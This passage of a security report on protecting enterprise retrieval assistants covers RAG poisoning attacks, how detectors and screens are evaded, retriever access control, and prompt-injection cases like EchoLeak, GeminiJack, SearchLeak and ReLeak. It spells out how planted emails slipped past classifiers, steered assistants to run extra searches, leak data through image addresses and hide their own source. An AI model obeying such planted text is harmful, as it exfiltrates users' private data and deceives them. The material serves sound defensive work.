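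An attacker who plants fewer texts succeeds less often, but can still succeed. In a collection of financial questions, cutting the planted texts from five to two lowered the success rate from 42 to 29 per cent. Chang and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG with a single text on questions from the same Wikipedia dataset and succeeded on 58 per cent of them. Their set-up differed, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the 88 per cent for five texts.

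Newer attacks are designed to work with a single document. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) allows the attacker one document per question in collections of up to 8.8 million passages. In *ToxicRAG*, a language model drafts a paragraph, tests it on a stand-in for the target system and revises it until the stand-in gives the false answer or the model reaches the revision limit. The paper's example is a paragraph meant to convince a model that Hugh Grant, rather than Greg Wise, played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*.

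Limiting how many documents each person may add would therefore make these attacks less reliable but would not stop them, because a customer who may file only one ticket a day can still get one text into the index.

### Screening documents on entry

If every planted text has to pass through the connector, a company could inspect documents there and reject the malicious ones. Whether it could then safely leave the assistant's permissions broad depends on how many malicious documents the inspection misses, particularly once attackers know about it.

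Chang and colleagues tried a low-compute screen based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their prefixes look like jumbled words, so the planted texts scored an average of 154, compared with 47 for genuine documents. But repeating the planted text once within the document lowered its score to 14, which made it look more natural than the genuine ones.

They also tested two defences that leave the document in the index. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attacker's success by less than ten percentage points in most collections, and had no effect once the attacker had prepared for several wordings. Blanking out ten random words in each document also had no effect. Blanking out only the prefix words helped, but a defender would not know which words those were, and the most common one in the financial collection was "business".

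CleanBase, the screen that Jin and colleagues propose, compares documents with one another because texts aimed at the same question tend to be alike. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It then removes every group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

The screen works well against ordinary attacks. The table gives averages over six collections. In the last two rows, the attacker knows about the screen and makes his texts less alike.

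| Version of PoisonedRAG | Planted texts missed | Attack success without the screen | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has no access to the retriever | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| Attacker has full access to the retriever | 34.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% |
| Attacker has a language model reword the texts | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Attacker knows every detail of the screen and the retriever | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

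Texts that differ more from one another to avoid the screen also work less well. But switching on the screen barely reduces the success of the attacker in the last row any further. An attacker who plants only one or two texts for a question does not need to disguise them, because CleanBase removes only groups of at least three. It could not have caught the single email in the Enron experiment. The screen therefore helps most against people who can add many documents, and least against a stranger who gets one message through.

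CleanBase also removes an average of 1.9 per cent of harmless documents, which at Tarnbrook would be 3,800. Jin and colleagues argue that this does little damage because other documents repeat the same facts, and in their tests the quality of the answers hardly changed. They then wrote questions about harmless documents that at least one of the screens they compared had flagged. With CleanBase in use, the retriever found the right document for 85 per cent of these questions, down from 94 per cent. A company may well lose more than a public collection does, because its leave policy may exist in only one document and monthly reports written from one template could look like a coordinated attack.

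Detectors that check each document separately struck a different balance between false alarms and missed attacks in the same tests. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that anyone can download, flagged 28 per cent of harmless documents and missed 36 per cent of the PoisonedRAG texts written without access to the retriever. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4 per cent of harmless documents but missed 98 per cent of those texts. Both check mainly for instructions, which a false passage need not contain.

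Hidden text should be easier to catch, because hiding it leaves traces in the file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of which contained an instruction that a reader would not see, for example because it was white, tiny or off the page. Their detector examined each file's structure and text. On files held out from training, it caught 971 of 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4 per cent. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25 per cent. To use these traces, a company has to screen files before the parser removes them.

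Even a 4 per cent false alarm rate creates a lot of checking. If Tarnbrook had 20,000 PDFs and ten contained hidden instructions, the detector would probably flag all ten, along with about 800 harmless files. The company would have to check roughly 80 files for each real attack, or discard all the flagged files unread.

All these PDFs were single pages from one generator, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not test attackers who adapt. They did test hiding methods that were not in the training data. When the instruction was spread through the text as an acrostic, the detector scored the harmful file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance. A simpler classifier that read only the text got a perfect score on the main test, but it had partly learned to recognise markers left by the generator. A detector of hidden text would also miss a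 visible sentence like the one in Eve's report.

### Count each writer as someone who can address the model

A rough calculation shows how much a screen helps. The chance that one planted text succeeds is

p = s × r × m

where s is the chance that it passes the screen, r the chance that the retriever then returns it, and m the chance that the model obeys. Take m as 0.005, the lowest rate in the public competition described earlier. That rate gave an attacker about a 63 per cent chance over 200 attempts, with no screen and certain retrieval. With r at 0.94, the average for a ten-token prefix, and a screen that misses one text in ten, his chance falls to about 9 per cent.

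That is a large gain for modest effort and a good reason to screen, but the calculation assumes that each text has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing. An attacker who finds a wording that the screen always misses can reuse it, which raises his chance over 200 attempts back to about 61 per cent. If the company uses a screen that he can download, he can search for that wording in private. Sometimes changing the format is enough to get past a screen, as with the *TriShieldRAG* filter.

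The permission map should therefore list anyone who can get even one text into a store as able to address the model in every session that searches that store. The number of texts a person can add and the quality of the screening affect the odds that an attack succeeds, but neither justifies giving those sessions wider permissions. At Tarnbrook, strangers can send hundreds of emails under invented names, while the wiki records an employee's login each time they try to plant text. Sessions that search the mailboxes therefore need the tightest limits on what they can read and do after a planted text gets through.

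## Make the retriever respect each user's read permissions

Tarnbrook's retriever runs under a service account that can read all 200,000 documents, so any document can end up in any session's prompt. To prevent this, the company has to limit each search to documents the user has permission to read.

### Whose permissions the search uses

When a salesperson asks what a colleague earns, the application sends the retriever her question without identifying her. The index can therefore check only the service account's permissions, and it returns salaries from the HR folder.

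With a delegated identity, the application sends the user's ID with the question, and the search covers only documents she is allowed to open. The nearest chunk might now come from a wiki page on pay bands.

The user ID has to come from the user's login. If the model fills it in when it calls the search tool, an instruction planted in the prompt could make it search as the head of HR.

A retriever can use a delegated identity in two ways. It can query each source store with a credential for the user, so that the wiki or mail server checks her permissions itself. Or it can search one shared index and accept only chunks whose labels include her. A shared index can rank mail and wiki pages in a single search, but the retriever's own account can still read everything in it. If a programmer forgets the label check in one function, the retriever becomes a confused deputy again. Databases such as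 PostgreSQL offer some protection through row-level security, a rule that an administrator writes once and the database applies to users' queries.

If Tarnbrook had used delegated identities for search from the day of installation, its permission map would have looked like this:

| Store | Sessions that retrieve from it | Data those sessions can read |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 500 | the wiki and the user's own mailbox, plus the tickets for support staff and the HR folder for HR staff |
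| Each mailbox | its owner's | whatever the owner may open |
| Ticket queue | 40 | wiki, ticket queue, own mailbox |
| HR folder | 6 | wiki, HR folder, own mailbox |

The wiki is the only source that 500 sessions still retrieve from. A stranger's email can enter the same prompt as an HR file only if it was sent to one of the six HR staff.

### Why an instruction to the model is not access control

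Telling the model to reveal salaries only to HR staff is not a safe substitute for filtering in the retriever, because the model cannot check a login. It has only text about who is asking. A user can claim to be the head of HR, and an attacker can plant a chunk containing a false notice that the rule no longer applies. The salaries are also already in the prompt, and in any log the application keeps of its prompts.

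Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, calls authorisation through instructions to the model unreliable. He also measured what models did when a faulty search gave them text that the user had no right to see. With prompts built from the Enron email archive, GPT-5.2 did not refuse to answer in any of 181 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not refuse in any of 40. Some answers included names from the forbidden emails. Thornton was testing the effect of leaked text, not an explicit order to withhold it, and newer models may obey such an order more often. A developer who relied on one would still be accepting some risk of failure, when the application could keep the text out of the prompt.

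The application can enforce each user's read permissions by dividing the index in advance, filtering before the similarity search, or filtering after it.

### Separate indexes

A company can divide its documents into partitions, each with its own index, and let each user search only the partitions they may read. If a salesperson's search excludes the HR index, no HR chunk can appear in her results, even if a programmer forgets a filter. Search quality doesn't suffer, because the search ranks only chunks she may read. Small indexes are also quick to search.

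The usual failure is a wrong entry in the table that assigns users to indexes, and a single one gives a user access to a whole partition. A document with several groups of readers also needs a copy in each group's index. The copies take up memory, and the company has to find all of them when it deletes the original.

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HONEYBEE*, measured how much memory the copies take. They used a million Wikipedia passages and generated permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. A role is a set of permissions that goes with a job. The table gives the memory needed relative to one shared index.

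| Pattern of permissions | Average share a user may read | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of departments, one role each | 3.6% | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Random, up to 3 roles each | 5.4% | 3.8 times | 75 times |
| Layered job functions, up to 3 roles each | 12.8% | 7 times | 134 times |
| Layered job functions, up to 9 roles each | 28.5% | 7 times | 408 times |

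With one index for each combination of roles, every user has a single index that contains exactly what they may read. Zhong and colleagues found this design only slightly faster than one index per role, so the extra memory it uses brings little benefit.

A company can avoid much of this overhead by grouping documents according to who may read them instead of building an index for each reader. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) start by assigning each document to a single block, in which all documents have exactly the same readers. A search covers every block the user may read and keeps the best results overall.

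Tarnbrook's stores are already close to this arrangement. The wiki is one block with 500 readers, the ticket queue is one with 40, the HR folder is one with six, and each mailbox is a block with a single reader. That makes 503 blocks and no extra copies. A salesperson's search covers two blocks, the wiki and her mailbox, and a support agent's covers three. The arrangement would be harder to maintain if staff restricted individual wiki pages, because each new set of readers would need its own block. In a company with thousands of individually shared files, a search might have to cover hundreds of small blocks. Han and colleagues therefore merge some blocks and copy others within a memory limit. Copying a block into one with fewer readers is safe, since all of those readers may already see it. Merging saves memory, but the merged index can contain documents that some of its users may not read,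 so those users' results need filtering.

### Filtering before the search

With one shared index, the retriever can use pre-filtering, which first collects the chunks the user may read and then compares only those with the question. Forbidden chunks never enter the ranking or leave the index. The results are also complete, because the search checks every permitted chunk.

*RACORN* (2026) notes that the work grows with the number of permitted chunks. Suppose each document is one chunk, and the wiki and a salesperson's mailbox together hold 4,000 documents, or 2 per cent of Tarnbrook's 200,000. Each question she asks then takes 4,000 comparisons, which is a small job. For somebody who may read 90 per cent of the documents, each question takes 180,000.

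Vector databases usually compare a question with only a small part of the collection. Many use a graph called HNSW, in which each embedding has links to similar ones. The search starts at one embedding, moves to neighbours that are closer to the question, and keeps a list of the best candidates. It occasionally misses a good match. Simple pre-filtering instead compares the question with every item that passes the filter, so *PipeANN-Filter* (2026) recommends it when few items pass. When a moderate share passes, it recommends checking each item against the filter as the graph search reaches it.

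Some databases build labels such as "public" into the index structure, which speeds up filtering on those labels. According to *RACORN*, such indexes cannot represent an access list that arrives with each query, and access rights change while the index is in use.

Pre-filtering fails when the labels are wrong. If the connector copies a file without its permission list, the retriever should treat the empty list as meaning that nobody may read the chunk. An application that treats an empty list as "no restrictions" will show the file to everyone.

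### Filtering after the search

The retriever can also use post-filtering, which means searching the whole index and then discarding the results the user isn't allowed to read. This is easy to add to an existing system, and it keeps forbidden text out of the prompt as long as the filtering happens before the application builds the prompt. But the forbidden chunks still reach the application, so they may end up in its logs or caches.

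The main cost is missing results. Take the salesperson who may read 2 per cent of the documents, and suppose that relevance has nothing to do with permission. If the retriever returns 20 chunks, the expected number that she may read is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4

and the chance that at least one survives the filter is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

For two questions out of three, the assistant would receive no chunks, although she can read 4,000 documents that might contain the answer. To leave her with ten chunks on average, the retriever would have to fetch 500, and nearly half the time she would still get fewer than ten. This failure is easy to overlook because the empty result looks the same as one for a question that no document answers.

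*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes the same shortage in graph-based indexes, where the filter sees only the search's list of candidates. It gives pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, as a common example. In the cost model of Han and colleagues, the list has to grow in proportion to the number of items in the index divided by the number the user may read, which is a factor of 50 for the salesperson. A search for ten results typically keeps 50 to 100 candidates, so hers would need 2,500 to 5,000.

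In practice, permissions are correlated with relevance, because people tend to have access to the documents they work with. If the salesperson asks about one of her own customers, the nearest chunks are probably from her own mail, and most of them pass the filter. If she asks about salaries, all 20 may come from the HR folder and be removed, while the wiki page on pay bands that she is allowed to read could rank 21st. Her average over many questions could look good even if one kind of question always failed.

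Duplicates make this worse. Suppose HR emails all 500 employees about parental leave. The index then holds 500 copies with identical embeddings, and a search on the subject may return 20 of them. If the retriever breaks ties at random, there is a 4 per cent chance that the salesperson's own copy is among the 20. Otherwise the filter discards all 20, even though she has the same email in her inbox.

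### How much speed costs in memory

Zhong and colleagues built HoneyBee as a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. It starts with a single partition, splits off the roles whose searches would speed up most for the memory used, and stops at a limit the administrator sets. The researchers compared it with a shared index filtered after the search, and tuned both to find 95 per cent of the best permitted results.

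With the hierarchy of departments, HoneyBee answered up to 6 times faster than the shared index and used 1.4 times the memory. That was close to the speed of one index per role, which used 3.5 times the memory. When each search returned 100 results instead of ten, HoneyBee was up to 13.5 times faster and used 1.24 times the memory. With random permissions, it ran at only 1.3 times the speed and used 1.9 times the memory, because the roles had no structure it could use to split the documents.

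For users with up to nine roles, who could read 28.5 per cent of the collection on average, the shared index was about as fast as one index per role. Han and colleagues also conclude that partitions suit users with narrow access, while a filtered shared index suits those with broad access. In their own tests with one role per query, their system was roughly 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee, partly because HoneyBee can spread one role's documents over several partitions.

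Both groups generated their permissions artificially, and HoneyBee's model of search quality leaves out any link between permission and relevance, so the speeds are a rough guide to what a company would see with its own permissions and questions. HoneyBee puts documents for several roles into one partition and filters the results afterwards. It makes filtered search faster, but it does not give the protection of an index that contains only documents the user may read.

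At Tarnbrook's size, speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Separate indexes for the HR folder and the mailboxes would use almost no extra memory and would still protect that data if a programmer made a mistake in a filter.

### Carrying SharePoint permissions into an index

A filter or partition depends on correct permissions, which are set in the source store. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how its engineers copied these permissions for a customer who wanted briefings based on highly sensitive files for several groups of users.

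1. An administrator gives the connector access to selected SharePoint sites, one at a time. The setting is called Sites.Selected. Microsoft warns against the broader Sites.Read.All, which opens every site in the organisation.
2. For each document, the connector asks SharePoint who may open it, including people whose access comes from a parent folder or site.
3. The connector records each user and group by a permanent ID, because names and email addresses can change.
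4. It stores these IDs with every chunk, in two fields called allowedUsers and allowedGroups.
5. When somebody asks a question, the application takes the person's ID and groups from their login and requests only chunks whose fields contain one of them.

The index applies the filter before it returns anything, so forbidden text never reaches the application. But the application writes the filter, and a faulty application could leave it out. The connector also updates the copied permissions only when it runs, so a person who has lost access to a file may still get answers from it until the next run.

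Groups need particular care. Microsoft's sample code joins the group IDs into a single string, but its filter expects a list. If a developer copied both, probably either the query would fail or people who depend on a group for access would be unable to find their documents. Microsoft also warns that ignoring group members leads to "silent overexposure", but doesn't explain how. If the filter admits only listed IDs, the more obvious result would be that some people can't find documents they are entitled to read. A developer in a hurry might then loosen the filter for everyone, which would expose documents.

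### Checking relationships at the time of the question

Permission lists copied onto chunks have to be rewritten when the permissions on a parent folder change. If Tarnbrook adds a seventh person by name to the HR folder, the connector has to update the label on every chunk from that folder. A relationship-based system instead stores the facts that determine permissions and works out whether a user has access when the request is made.

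OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* gives an example of such rules. A person may view a document if they are listed as its viewer, or if they may view the folder that contains it. The same rule applies to folders inside folders. Tarnbrook could then admit the seventh person by adding one fact, that she is a viewer of the HR folder. OpenFGA would decide whether she may read a medical note by following the link from the note to its folder and finding her listed as a viewer.

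OpenFGA suggests two ways to connect this to a retriever. The application can check each chunk that the search returns, which works well for small numbers of chunks. For larger numbers, it can request a list of everything the user may read and keep only the results on that list. Both methods filter after the search has chosen its candidates, so a user with narrow access may still get no results. Microsoft advises against filtering after the search because the application has already received the forbidden text. OpenFGA aims to remove that text before the model receives it. Which approach suits a company depends on how well it protects the application and its logs.

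The application can also pass the list to the index before the search. Maheshwar, in *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC*, demonstrates both orders with SpiceDB, an open-source permission system. In his example, a user named Kim may read two documents, one of which gives the number of paid holidays as 50. The assistant answers her question about holidays correctly. Maheshwar then deletes Kim's permission for that document, without changing the index, and asks again. This time the assistant replies that its context contains no figure.

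Maheshwar works for AuthZed, which offers SpiceDB as a hosted service. His demonstration uses two documents, so it cannot show how the method performs with 200,000. In his version that filters after the search, the search returns only four chunks. If permission and relevance were unrelated, a user who may read 2 per cent of a large collection would have about an 8 per cent chance of being allowed to read at least one of them.

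Relationship checks are only as current as the facts in the permission system. If the documents are stored in SharePoint, somebody still has to copy each permission change into that system, which reintroduces the delay. The method works best when the source store uses the permission system to decide who may open a file.

### When the search follows links to other documents

All of these methods check the results of a similarity search. Some retrievers then use a knowledge graph, which links each chunk to the people, companies and projects it mentions, to get from the chunks they have found to related ones. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, but the links can lead to documents that the user isn't allowed to open.

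Suppose Tarnbrook added such a graph. The wiki page on parental leave names an HR adviser called Dana, and the HR folder contains a medical note about her. A salesperson asks about leave, and the filtered search correctly returns the wiki page. The retriever then follows links from the page to Dana and from Dana to every chunk that mentions her, including the medical note. If the permission check runs only during the similarity search, the note enters the prompt.

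Thornton calls this a retrieval pivot and measured it on three collections. The first was a set of documents he had generated for four organisations sharing a system, and the second was 50,000 Enron emails divided by department. The third was a set of annual reports that 20 American companies had filed with the SEC, the financial regulator, divided by industry. He gave every document an owner and a sensitivity level, then asked ordinary questions as a user with limited access, with no planted text in any of the collections.

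| Collection | Questions that brought in a forbidden item | Forbidden items per question | Items retrieved without a second check | Items retrieved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated company documents | 334 of 350 | 16.0 | 110 | 56 |
| Enron emails | 139 of 200 | 7.1 | 45 | 25 |
| SEC filings | 17 of 200 | 0.4 | 39 | 22 |

The similarity search alone retrieved no forbidden items in any collection. Every leak happened exactly two links away from a permitted chunk, because the graph connects two chunks through something both mention. The SEC filings leaked least, which Thornton attributes to their formal language, which has fewer distinctive names connecting different industries.

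Removing shared names from the graph would not have solved the problem. Thornton regenerated the company documents without any deliberately shared names and used questions designed to cross between organisations. Forbidden items still entered in 93 per cent of cases, through details such as dates and sums of money that appear in everybody's documents. A better embedding model made the problem slightly worse, probably because it found more relevant starting points with more links to follow.

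His remedy is to check permissions again after the retriever has followed the links. This reduced the number of forbidden items to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. The zero was guaranteed, because the check uses the same labels as the measurement. The experiment is more useful for showing where the check has to go. A company that filters its similarity search correctly can still leak documents on most questions if it adds a graph without a second check.

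Thornton calls the remedy "per-hop authorization", but his version checks the collected items only after the retriever has followed every link. It also removes more than it needs to, because the entries for people, companies and dates belong to no organisation and so all fail the check. In the generated collection, it left 56 of 94 permitted items. Thornton accepts the criticism that this effectively switches off the part of the graph that connects documents.

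He proposes a finer version but has not tested it. Each entry would list the organisations whose documents mention it, and the retriever could pass through the entry on behalf of any of them. The strict check would apply only to chunks. But an entry reaches the prompt with its name, type and three main relationships, and a relationship such as "Dana, treated by, Dr Hale" may come from a document that the user cannot open, even if she can open another that names Dana. Tarnbrook would therefore need a permission label on each relationship as well as on each chunk.

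### Facts that follow from permitted documents

A user can also learn a secret when every permission check works. Suppose a wiki page on budgets gives the total pay of a two-person sales team as £90,000, and one of the two has a letter in her mailbox stating that she earns £42,000. She asks what her colleague earns. The retriever returns the page and the letter, and the model subtracts her pay from the total and tells her £48,000, though she never opened the HR folder.

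She could have worked this out by hand only if she had known that the budget page existed. An assistant searches thousands of documents for each question and puts the relevant ones side by side. Document permissions cannot prevent the inference, because she is allowed to read both documents.

Graph retrieval may make it easier to collect facts of this kind. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* finds that such systems may leak less of the original text than ordinary retrieval but are much more vulnerable to attackers who want names and the relationships between them. In *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who cannot see the graph and tries to rebuild it with a limited number of questions, using earlier answers to choose each new one. Neither paper tests users with different permissions,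 but their attacks suggest that a reviewer should consider what someone could learn by combining many individually harmless answers, as well as what each answer reveals.

Tarnbrook can close the budget page to the sales team or publish totals only for larger teams. To find similar pages, a reviewer could log in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant for the facts the company most wants to protect. If an answer is correct, its citations show which documents to restrict.

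## Narrow what a single request can search

With delegated identities, Tarnbrook's retriever returns only what the person asking is allowed to read. But the six HR staff are allowed to read both their own mail and the HR folder, so a single search by one of them can still put an email from a stranger and a colleague's medical note in the same prompt.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The HR staff's sessions still have all three even when user permissions are correct. Blocking the ways to send data out is a separate design task, but Tarnbrook can also keep private data and strangers' text apart by limiting what each request searches.

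### Four attacks on assistants that search widely

Since January 2025, security researchers have demonstrated four attacks of this kind, three on Microsoft's Copilot and one on Google's Gemini Enterprise. In the Copilot attacks, the assistant leaked only data its user was allowed to read.

| Attack | Way in | Data within reach | Way out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | an email | whatever was in Copilot's prompt, including the earlier conversation | an image address, by way of Microsoft Teams | May 2025 |
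| GeminiJack | a shared document, calendar invitation or email | every Google Workspace source connected to the assistant | an image address | by November 2025 |
| SearchLeak | a link that the employee clicked | mail, calendar and files that the employee could open | an image address, by way of Bing | by 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak | an email | mail, documents and other data that the employee could open | Bing, generated files, or code that Copilot ran | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

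Aim Labs, then the research group of Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the group got its email past the classifiers that Microsoft uses to detect planted instructions. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. It was also long, and repeated the instructions under headings such as onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. After the pipeline split the email into chunks, each chunk was close to a different set of questions. At Tarnbrook, a question about parental leave could well have retrieved the chunk on leave of absence.

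Aim Labs had considered a subtler method, swapping or adding a few characters in a text. This leaves the text readable to a language model but can change its embedding considerably. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not plan what embeddings the altered copies would have, and the headings were enough.

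The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, which included the conversation so far and anything Copilot had fetched from the user's mail, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Copilot then put this information into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside addresses only when they were in the usual format, and the researchers used another. The page also accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the information to the attacker's server. Like Eve's report, the email also told the model not to mention it, so the answer did not cite the email.

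Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. According to the case study *EchoLeak*, Microsoft began stripping images and the unusual link format from incoming outside mail, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. Of these changes, only the options narrow the search. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

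Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He considers this a breach of least privilege, because an email from outside the organisation should not be able to make the model use internal data. In EchoLeak, though, the attacker could get only what was already in the prompt, so the victim's questions determined which data was exposed.

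Researchers at Noma Security found that in an attack they called GeminiJack, an attacker could plant instructions in a document about budgets and share it with an employee, who according to SecurityWeek would receive no notification. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces Noma's account of the steps that follow. The employee searches for something routine, such as "Q4 Budget plans", and the retriever returns the planted document. Gemini treats the instructions in it as further queries and searches all its connected sources for words such as "acquisition". It puts the results into an image address, and the employee's browser sends them out when it tries to load the image.

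An employee who asked only about budgets could therefore leak mail about a takeover. Noma also warned that an attacker could steal years of email and whole document collections with one planted text. Gemini could search that much, but a single answer would probably have leaked far less, since the model had to write the stolen text into a web address.

The attack could reach so much data because of how companies set up the product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma as explaining that an administrator chooses the data sources in advance, and the system then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries". A question about the canteen menu would therefore have access to the same sources as one about an acquisition.

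### What Google changed after GeminiJack

Google is publicly known to have changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, Google's platform for building search tools, work with their underlying retrieval and indexing systems, and to have separated the two products completely. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or retrieval-augmented generation as Gemini Enterprise.

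The separation should mean that a fault in how one product handles retrieved text no longer automatically affects the other. But it only divides the products, and the attack depended on one assistant searching mail, calendars and documents together. The published accounts do not show that Google stopped Gemini Enterprise from doing that. Sasi Levi of Noma says in SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google has not disclosed the technical details and that his team does not know which parts of the design changed. Noma nevertheless reports that the fix deals with the confusion between instructions and content. A customer has reason to treat that claim with caution, because no current model can guarantee by itself that it will keep the two separate.

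Google has since put the products back under a shared brand. Techzine's *Google Gemini Enterprise to become the AI platform for everyone* reports that from April 2026 Google offers all Vertex AI services only through its new Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Services can share a brand without sharing a retrieval system, so the rebranding may not have undone the fix. A company that relies on the separation should ask Google whether it still exists.

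### SearchLeak and ReLeak

The attacker in SearchLeak sent the victim a link to Microsoft's own website with instructions written into the address, and did not have to plant anything in an index. When the victim clicked the link and the page opened, Copilot Enterprise Search, a version of Copilot for finding company documents, treated that part of the address as a question and began to act on it. The attack needed only that one click, and the victim did not have to type anything.

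Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Copilot looked up an email and put its subject line into an image address. Some subject lines contain sign-in codes. The same method could have reached the victim's calendar, SharePoint documents and OneDrive files. Microsoft had a step that made images in Copilot's answers harmless, but it ran only when an answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, an approved site, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address.

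A narrower search would have reduced the loss in this attack. If the page had searched only SharePoint until the user chose otherwise, it could not have returned the email title, as long as the link could not also choose the sources. Keeping outside mail out of the index would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker's text arrived as the question.

Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three further attacks on Copilot. They came from the group that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. An outside email was again enough, and the victim did not have to open it. When Copilot processed the email during an ordinary request, it could follow the instructions, retrieve data that the employee was allowed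 to read and send it out in one of three ways:

- Copilot put the data into an image address, which Bing then fetched.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data in a web address, which Microsoft's background services later visited. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the data could leave even after the conversation had ended.
- Copilot ran Python code that contacted the attacker's server directly, although Microsoft had meant to isolate that code from the network.

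The researchers did not show all three working together, but an attacker needed only one. Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak's route through Bing by mid-June 2026, and Cato reported the new flaws, including another route through Bing, between 29 July and 20 August. Cato's researchers complain that Microsoft has made too little progress since EchoLeak. Their company sells protection against such attacks, so the complaint deserves some discount. But more than a year after the first repair, an outside email could still enter the same session as the employee's private files.

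All four attacks were researchers' demonstrations, and nobody has reported a real theft that used them. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, records that Google fixed the flaw before any harm occurred. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports no known active use of SearchLeak, and Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to a "campaign" against victims, which the researchers' findings do not support. The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because an answer that hides its source and sends data through Microsoft's own services would leave an employee with little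 to report.

### Choose the sources before the model reads them

For each request, the application should search only the sources that the task needs. The model is a bad choice for selecting those sources once it has read retrieved text, because in GeminiJack planted text led the model to run extra searches.

The user can choose what a request searches by ticking the wiki or the HR folder before she asks her question. Google has moved some way towards this with Projects, a Gemini Enterprise feature in which employees share particular sources with an agent, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. When a task always needs the same kind of material, fixed code can make the choice. For example, a "summarise this ticket" button can pass the ticket's number to a function that fetches only that ticket.

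Some users will find ticking boxes tiresome. A model could instead suggest sources from the user's question alone, before any search, and the application could then search only those sources until the answer is finished. If the model guessed wrong, the user would have to try again. This would not have helped against SearchLeak, where the attacker wrote the question. A search page should therefore let a link fill in the question but wait for the user to start the search, so that she at least has a chance to read it first.

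The application has to enforce the choice of sources, whoever makes it. It should send the retriever the list of permitted sources along with the user's ID, and the retriever should refuse to search any others. The model must not be able to change either the list or the ID.

Outside mail needs a stricter rule than other sources, because anyone can write it. *EchoLeak* recommends sorting sources by how far the company trusts them and answering from one group at a time. The assistant would use internal sources by default and read outside content only when the user asked for it. It could still summarise a particular message from a stranger, but without searching private files in the same request. According to the paper, this should prevent scope violations, though its comparison of defences is theoretical and includes no experiments. After EchoLeak, the security company Truesec advised organisations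 to consider blocking Copilot from company mail altogether.

A rule based on the sender's address will miss some outside text, such as a stranger's message forwarded by a colleague or a customer's complaint pasted into a wiki page. The company can quarantine forwarded messages along with the originals, or label outside text and keep the label attached wherever the text is copied.

Tarnbrook should also cap the number of results. If one of ten chunks in the prompt is the attacker's, he can steal from at most the other nine, plus the earlier conversation. But an assistant that can search repeatedly may collect ten more chunks each time, so 20 searches would expose about 200 chunks to a planted instruction. The cap therefore has to cover the whole request, such as 30 chunks across three searches. This limits bulk theft but does little to protect a single valuable document, because a search for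 one person's salary may return it in the first ten results. A cap can also cut off a legitimate answer, such as a list of every open complaint, so the window should display a notice when a request has reached it.

Finally, access should end when the task does. Text retrieved from the HR folder stays in the conversation even after the connection to the folder is closed, and EchoLeak could take anything there. If the HR employee asks about a medical note at nine and the wiki's leave policy at eleven, the note may still be in the prompt for the second question. The application should start the second task with an empty prompt and a new list of sources. She would then have to reopen the note to ask a follow-up question that relies on it.

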